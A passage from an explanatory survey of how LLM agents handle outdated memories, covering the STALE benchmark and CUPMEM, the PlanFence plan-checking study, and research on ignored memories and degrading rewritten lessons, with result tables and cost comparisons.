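- **False premise.** The user asks for a bike maintenance plan, on the grounds that she rides every day. A good answer challenges the premise.
- **Ordinary request.** The user asks for help planning this week's commute and mentions neither the bike nor the leg. A good answer takes the injury into account without a reminder.

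In the table, the number before each slash is for conflicts about the same fact, and the number after it is for conflicts that depend on a consequence. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory programs that use GPT-4o-mini as their language model.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
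| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the nine plain models, all from March 2026 or earlier. It usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but it accepted most false premises. The plain models had both relevant conversations in their input, so their failures look like brittleness rather than a lack of information, although a model might also overlook one message among so many. A model may also accept a false premise because it generally tends to go along with users, rather than because it relies on an old memory.

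Of the five existing memory programs that Chao and colleagues tested, only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini on its own. LightMem retrieved the new fact for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions, so it had usually stored it. The problem arose earlier, when the new fact arrived and LightMem usually left the old one unchanged. In 60.5% of cases, the three memories it retrieved at that point included the outdated one, but it marked only 3.3% of these outdated memories as needing an update. The old and new facts then stayed in the store together.

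CUPMEM, the prototype repair, is designed to resolve the conflict as soon as new information arrives. It identifies what has changed and searches for memories on the same or related subjects, so news of an injury leads it to check notes about travel and exercise. A language model then decides whether to keep each memory, replace it, mark it as stale or mark the current situation as unknown. CUPMEM answers the user's questions using only memories still marked as current.

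CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The improvement was much smaller on ordinary requests, where it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory program. Blocking an outdated memory evidently doesn't ensure that the new fact influences the assistant's advice.

Every scenario in STALE contains a conflict, so the scores don't measure how often CUPMEM would retire a memory that is still true. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday.

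### Current facts and an outdated plan

When a fact changes, an agent also has to update any stored conclusions that it drew from that fact. Suppose one agent plans to ship an order, and the customer then cancels the order. A second agent that retrieves the latest plan and the latest instructions may still follow the plan and ship the order.

Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, studied this problem in teams of five language-model agents that made reservations, filled orders and deployed software. The researchers began with 30 exploratory runs in which a requirement changed partway through. Before looking at the results, they set a threshold of 15 runs in which the acting agent still held the old requirement. The test failed because they found only three.

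Chen and colleagues defined another measure after inspecting the runs, so they treat its result as a reason to investigate further rather than as confirmation. In 15 of the 30 runs, the agent had the updated requirement but took the wrong action because it followed a plan derived from the old one. In another ten, it also had the updated requirement and a plan derived from the old one, but acted correctly.

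They then ran a controlled comparison in which the requirement always changed after planning and before the action. One group of agents used a program called PlanFence, which relies on the application to link each stored plan to the exact versions of the records it came from. Before an important action, PlanFence follows these links and compares three versions of each record: the one the plan was based on, the one the acting agent holds, and the current one from the record's owner. If all three match, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent gets any update it lacks and makes a new plan, which PlanFence checks again. PlanFence blocks the action if there is still a mismatch or if a record is missing.

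Agents with PlanFence completed all 30 tasks, as did agents with a central store that kept the same links. Agents that only refreshed their copy of the requirement completed none. The experiment's design nearly guaranteed this failure, because these agents refreshed their copy only after choosing an action.

In a later, fairer version of this comparison, the acting agent received the new requirement before it chose. It chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks, but the team completed none of them. An auditing agent was still using the old requirement and undid the correct actions. PlanFence avoided this by also passing the new requirement to the auditor.

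In another test, an existing checking program missed all 30 outdated plans that one agent had passed to another. The program could already compare versions, but it had records only of what the receiving agent had read, so it lacked the information about which versions to compare. When the experimenters also gave it the versions each plan was based on, it caught all 30.

In 1979, Jon Doyle described a precursor of such links, the truth maintenance system. This program records the reasons for its beliefs, a task Harman thought was too much for human memory. When a reason fails, the program withdraws the belief unless another recorded reason still supports it, and then checks any beliefs that depended on it.

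Doyle's system starts from the changed fact and works forwards to everything that depends on it, whereas PlanFence starts from a plan that an agent is about to use and works backwards. PlanFence therefore does no work on plans that are never reused. It is also cruder, because any new version of a listed record triggers a new plan, even if the change doesn't matter. Neither approach can show that the original reasoning was good. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, two of the 30 recorded decisions were wrong even though nothing had changed.

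### Correct memories that agents don't use

An agent may also have the right fact available and act on a different one. Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents on tasks in customer support, computer operations and personal assistance in *When Does Memory Help?*. For example, a customer and an agent agree on a refund in one session and change the amount in another. The agent has to pay the refund in a later session, and the final amount is available only from the earlier sessions.

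The table shows how gpt-4.1-mini did with each kind of memory when a fact had changed. The ranges cover the three subject areas. Costs are for simpler customer-support tasks, in which nothing changed.

| Memory | Success when a fact had changed | Cost per session, in US cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.046 |
| List of facts, with old values overwritten | 75–100% | 0.066 |
| Retrieval of similar passages | 35–70% | 0.073 |
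| Summary, rewritten after each session | 70–100% | 0.095 |
| List of facts plus retrieval | 50–80% | 0.111 |
| Full transcripts | 95–100% | 0.126 |

Retrieval did worse because it can return the old and new amounts together, with nothing to show which is newer. Full transcripts also contain both amounts, but in the order people mentioned them. Adding retrieval to the list of facts made results worse because retrieval brought back old values that the list had overwritten.

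With retrieval, the correct value was among the retrieved passages in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30, so Mishra and Mishra report that it ignored a correct memory 45% of the time. This is an upper estimate, because their program searches the agent's commands for the exact value and can miss one written differently. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the program in seven, all for this reason. The 45% also includes cases in which the agent retrieved both the old and new values and used the old one. In those cases, invalidating the old value would have helped more than improving recall.

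The results with retrieval also depended heavily on the model. Across three models and the three subject areas, the success rate when a fact had changed ranged from 30% to 95% with retrieval, from 70% to 100% with the list of facts, and from 80% to 100% with summaries. The newer Claude Sonnet 5, tested only on customer support, succeeded 75% of the time with retrieval and every time with the list of facts or summaries.

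A low score doesn't always mean that memory failed. Even with full transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time on the customer-support tasks. It quoted the right refund but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier confirmation of what the customer had said. Asking for approval might be the better response in a real company.

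Mishra and Mishra also deliberately added outdated records to the customer-support memories. When they added these records at a rate of 30%, the combination of facts and retrieval lost 25 percentage points, the only statistically significant drop. The list of facts lost 20 points, which was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

An agent loses nothing it needs when a summary replaces one refund amount with another. But a summary of how to do a task may leave out details that look incidental even though the method depends on them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn their experiences into general lessons and keep revising them.

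One test used 19 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new case. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without any memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

The starting score of 100% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. They also ran a broader test ten times, and its smaller drop is a better estimate of the harm. The test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory at least once in ten attempts. The model's average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten.

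Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do when updating its lessons, to find out which part of the process caused the damage.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
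| Kept the original solutions instead of writing lessons | 76.6% |

Avoiding rewrites helped, as did hiding the earlier lessons, which could bias new ones. But every version did worse than keeping the original solutions, so writing a lesson even once seems to lose something useful.

More capable agents had the same problem when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, rose to 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, but remained above the 40% it scored without memory.

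An agent may also repeat an error after someone deletes the faulty rule that caused it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a possible cycle in which an agent follows a faulty rule, saves a record of what it did, and later draws a new rule from that record and repeats the error. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but these don't prove that one error caused the next.

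Researchers in one study propose that agents keep records of what they did and what happened, but discard the advice they draw from those records. For each task, their agent either uses similar records directly or writes temporary advice from them. They tested this on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments, using three language models. After ten rounds of experience, their agent's average success was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for agents that used only the records, 49.0% for agents with stored rules and 49.3% for agents with both.

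They also compared agents that discarded their advice with otherwise similar ones that stored it for later tasks.

| Model and task | Discarded advice | Stored advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding advice helped in all four comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. It can't completely break the cycle, because bad advice can still affect the records the agent keeps.

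The tasks in both studies followed the same rules throughout, so the lessons didn't become outdated. Some lessons were wrong from the start, and others no longer included the conditions under which they applied, which leads to false matches. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled an agent that had to clean the object first.

This may explain why rewritten summaries did well for Mishra and Mishra and badly for Zhang and colleagues. In the refund tasks, the new amount replaced the old one completely. Each series also had only about five sessions, so errors had little time to build up. A lesson about a method can remain useful for hundreds of tasks, and each rewrite risks losing a condition that a later task will need.

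### What the remedies cost

The remedies address different failures, so an agent may need more than one of them.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Entries that go stale at a fairly steady rate | Replacing entries that are still good | Changes before the expiry date |
| Checks before use | Changes in known inputs | A delay before each important action | Inputs that nobody listed |
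| Dependency records | Conclusions that outlast the facts behind them | Recording and storing the links | Dependencies that nobody recorded |
| Raw episodes | Errors and lost details from summarizing | More text to store and read | Old and new facts that sit side by side |

Expiry dates take the fewest resources to run, but none of these studies of agent memory tested them directly. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' agent, which gives less weight to older results when it decides how to use its records. With the best setting, which halves a result's weight after about 350 steps of the agent's log, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded at 96.0% of the household chores, compared with 88.7% when old results kept their full weight. Reducing the weight faster gave 87.3% at one setting and 90.0% at an even faster one. This is weak evidence about how to set expiry dates, because the pattern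 is so uneven and the tasks never changed.

Chen and colleagues measured the delay from checks in more detail by replaying recorded tasks over simulated mobile networks. PlanFence delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds, however often the records changed. Sending every change to every agent immediately took 52 milliseconds per action when changes were rare and 1,196 when they were frequent. Immediate updates were therefore faster or about as fast up to roughly one change per action, and PlanFence's checks before use were faster when changes were more frequent.

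An agent could also make a new plan before every action. In the live experiments, a model call took about 600 milliseconds, so a check takes roughly a third as long as replanning. Checking therefore saves much less than in the invented example, where the ratio was 1 to 80. The saving would probably be larger for AgentReuse's travel plans, which took 25 seconds or more to produce.

Checks can also block every action when records change faster than an agent can replan. When relevant records changed twice a second and replanning took two seconds, each new plan was out of date by the time it was ready, and PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. When equally frequent changes affected only unrelated records, it allowed all 30. Blocking an irreversible action may be much better than making a mistake, but blocking every action doesn't solve the problem.

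Agents that used raw episodes did well both with changing refunds and with puzzles, but raw episodes are expensive to reread. In Mishra and Mishra's tests, full transcripts cost about 2.7 times as much as having no memory, even though each series was short. Wang and colleagues' agent keeps this cost down by retrieving only a few relevant records, and it made fewer model calls on average than the agents with stored rules. The refund tasks show that an agent that retrieves raw records still needs dates or links to tell old facts from new ones.

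Dependency records work only for dependencies that someone has noticed. A program can link a shipping plan to the order behind it because the planning agent received the order as input. But when a user says that she cycles to work, nobody records that this depends on her having healthy legs. CUPMEM handles such cases by having a language model guess which memories might be affected by new information, such as news that she has injured her leg. This can find unrecorded dependencies, but it needs extra model calls when new information arrives, and some of the guesses will be wrong.
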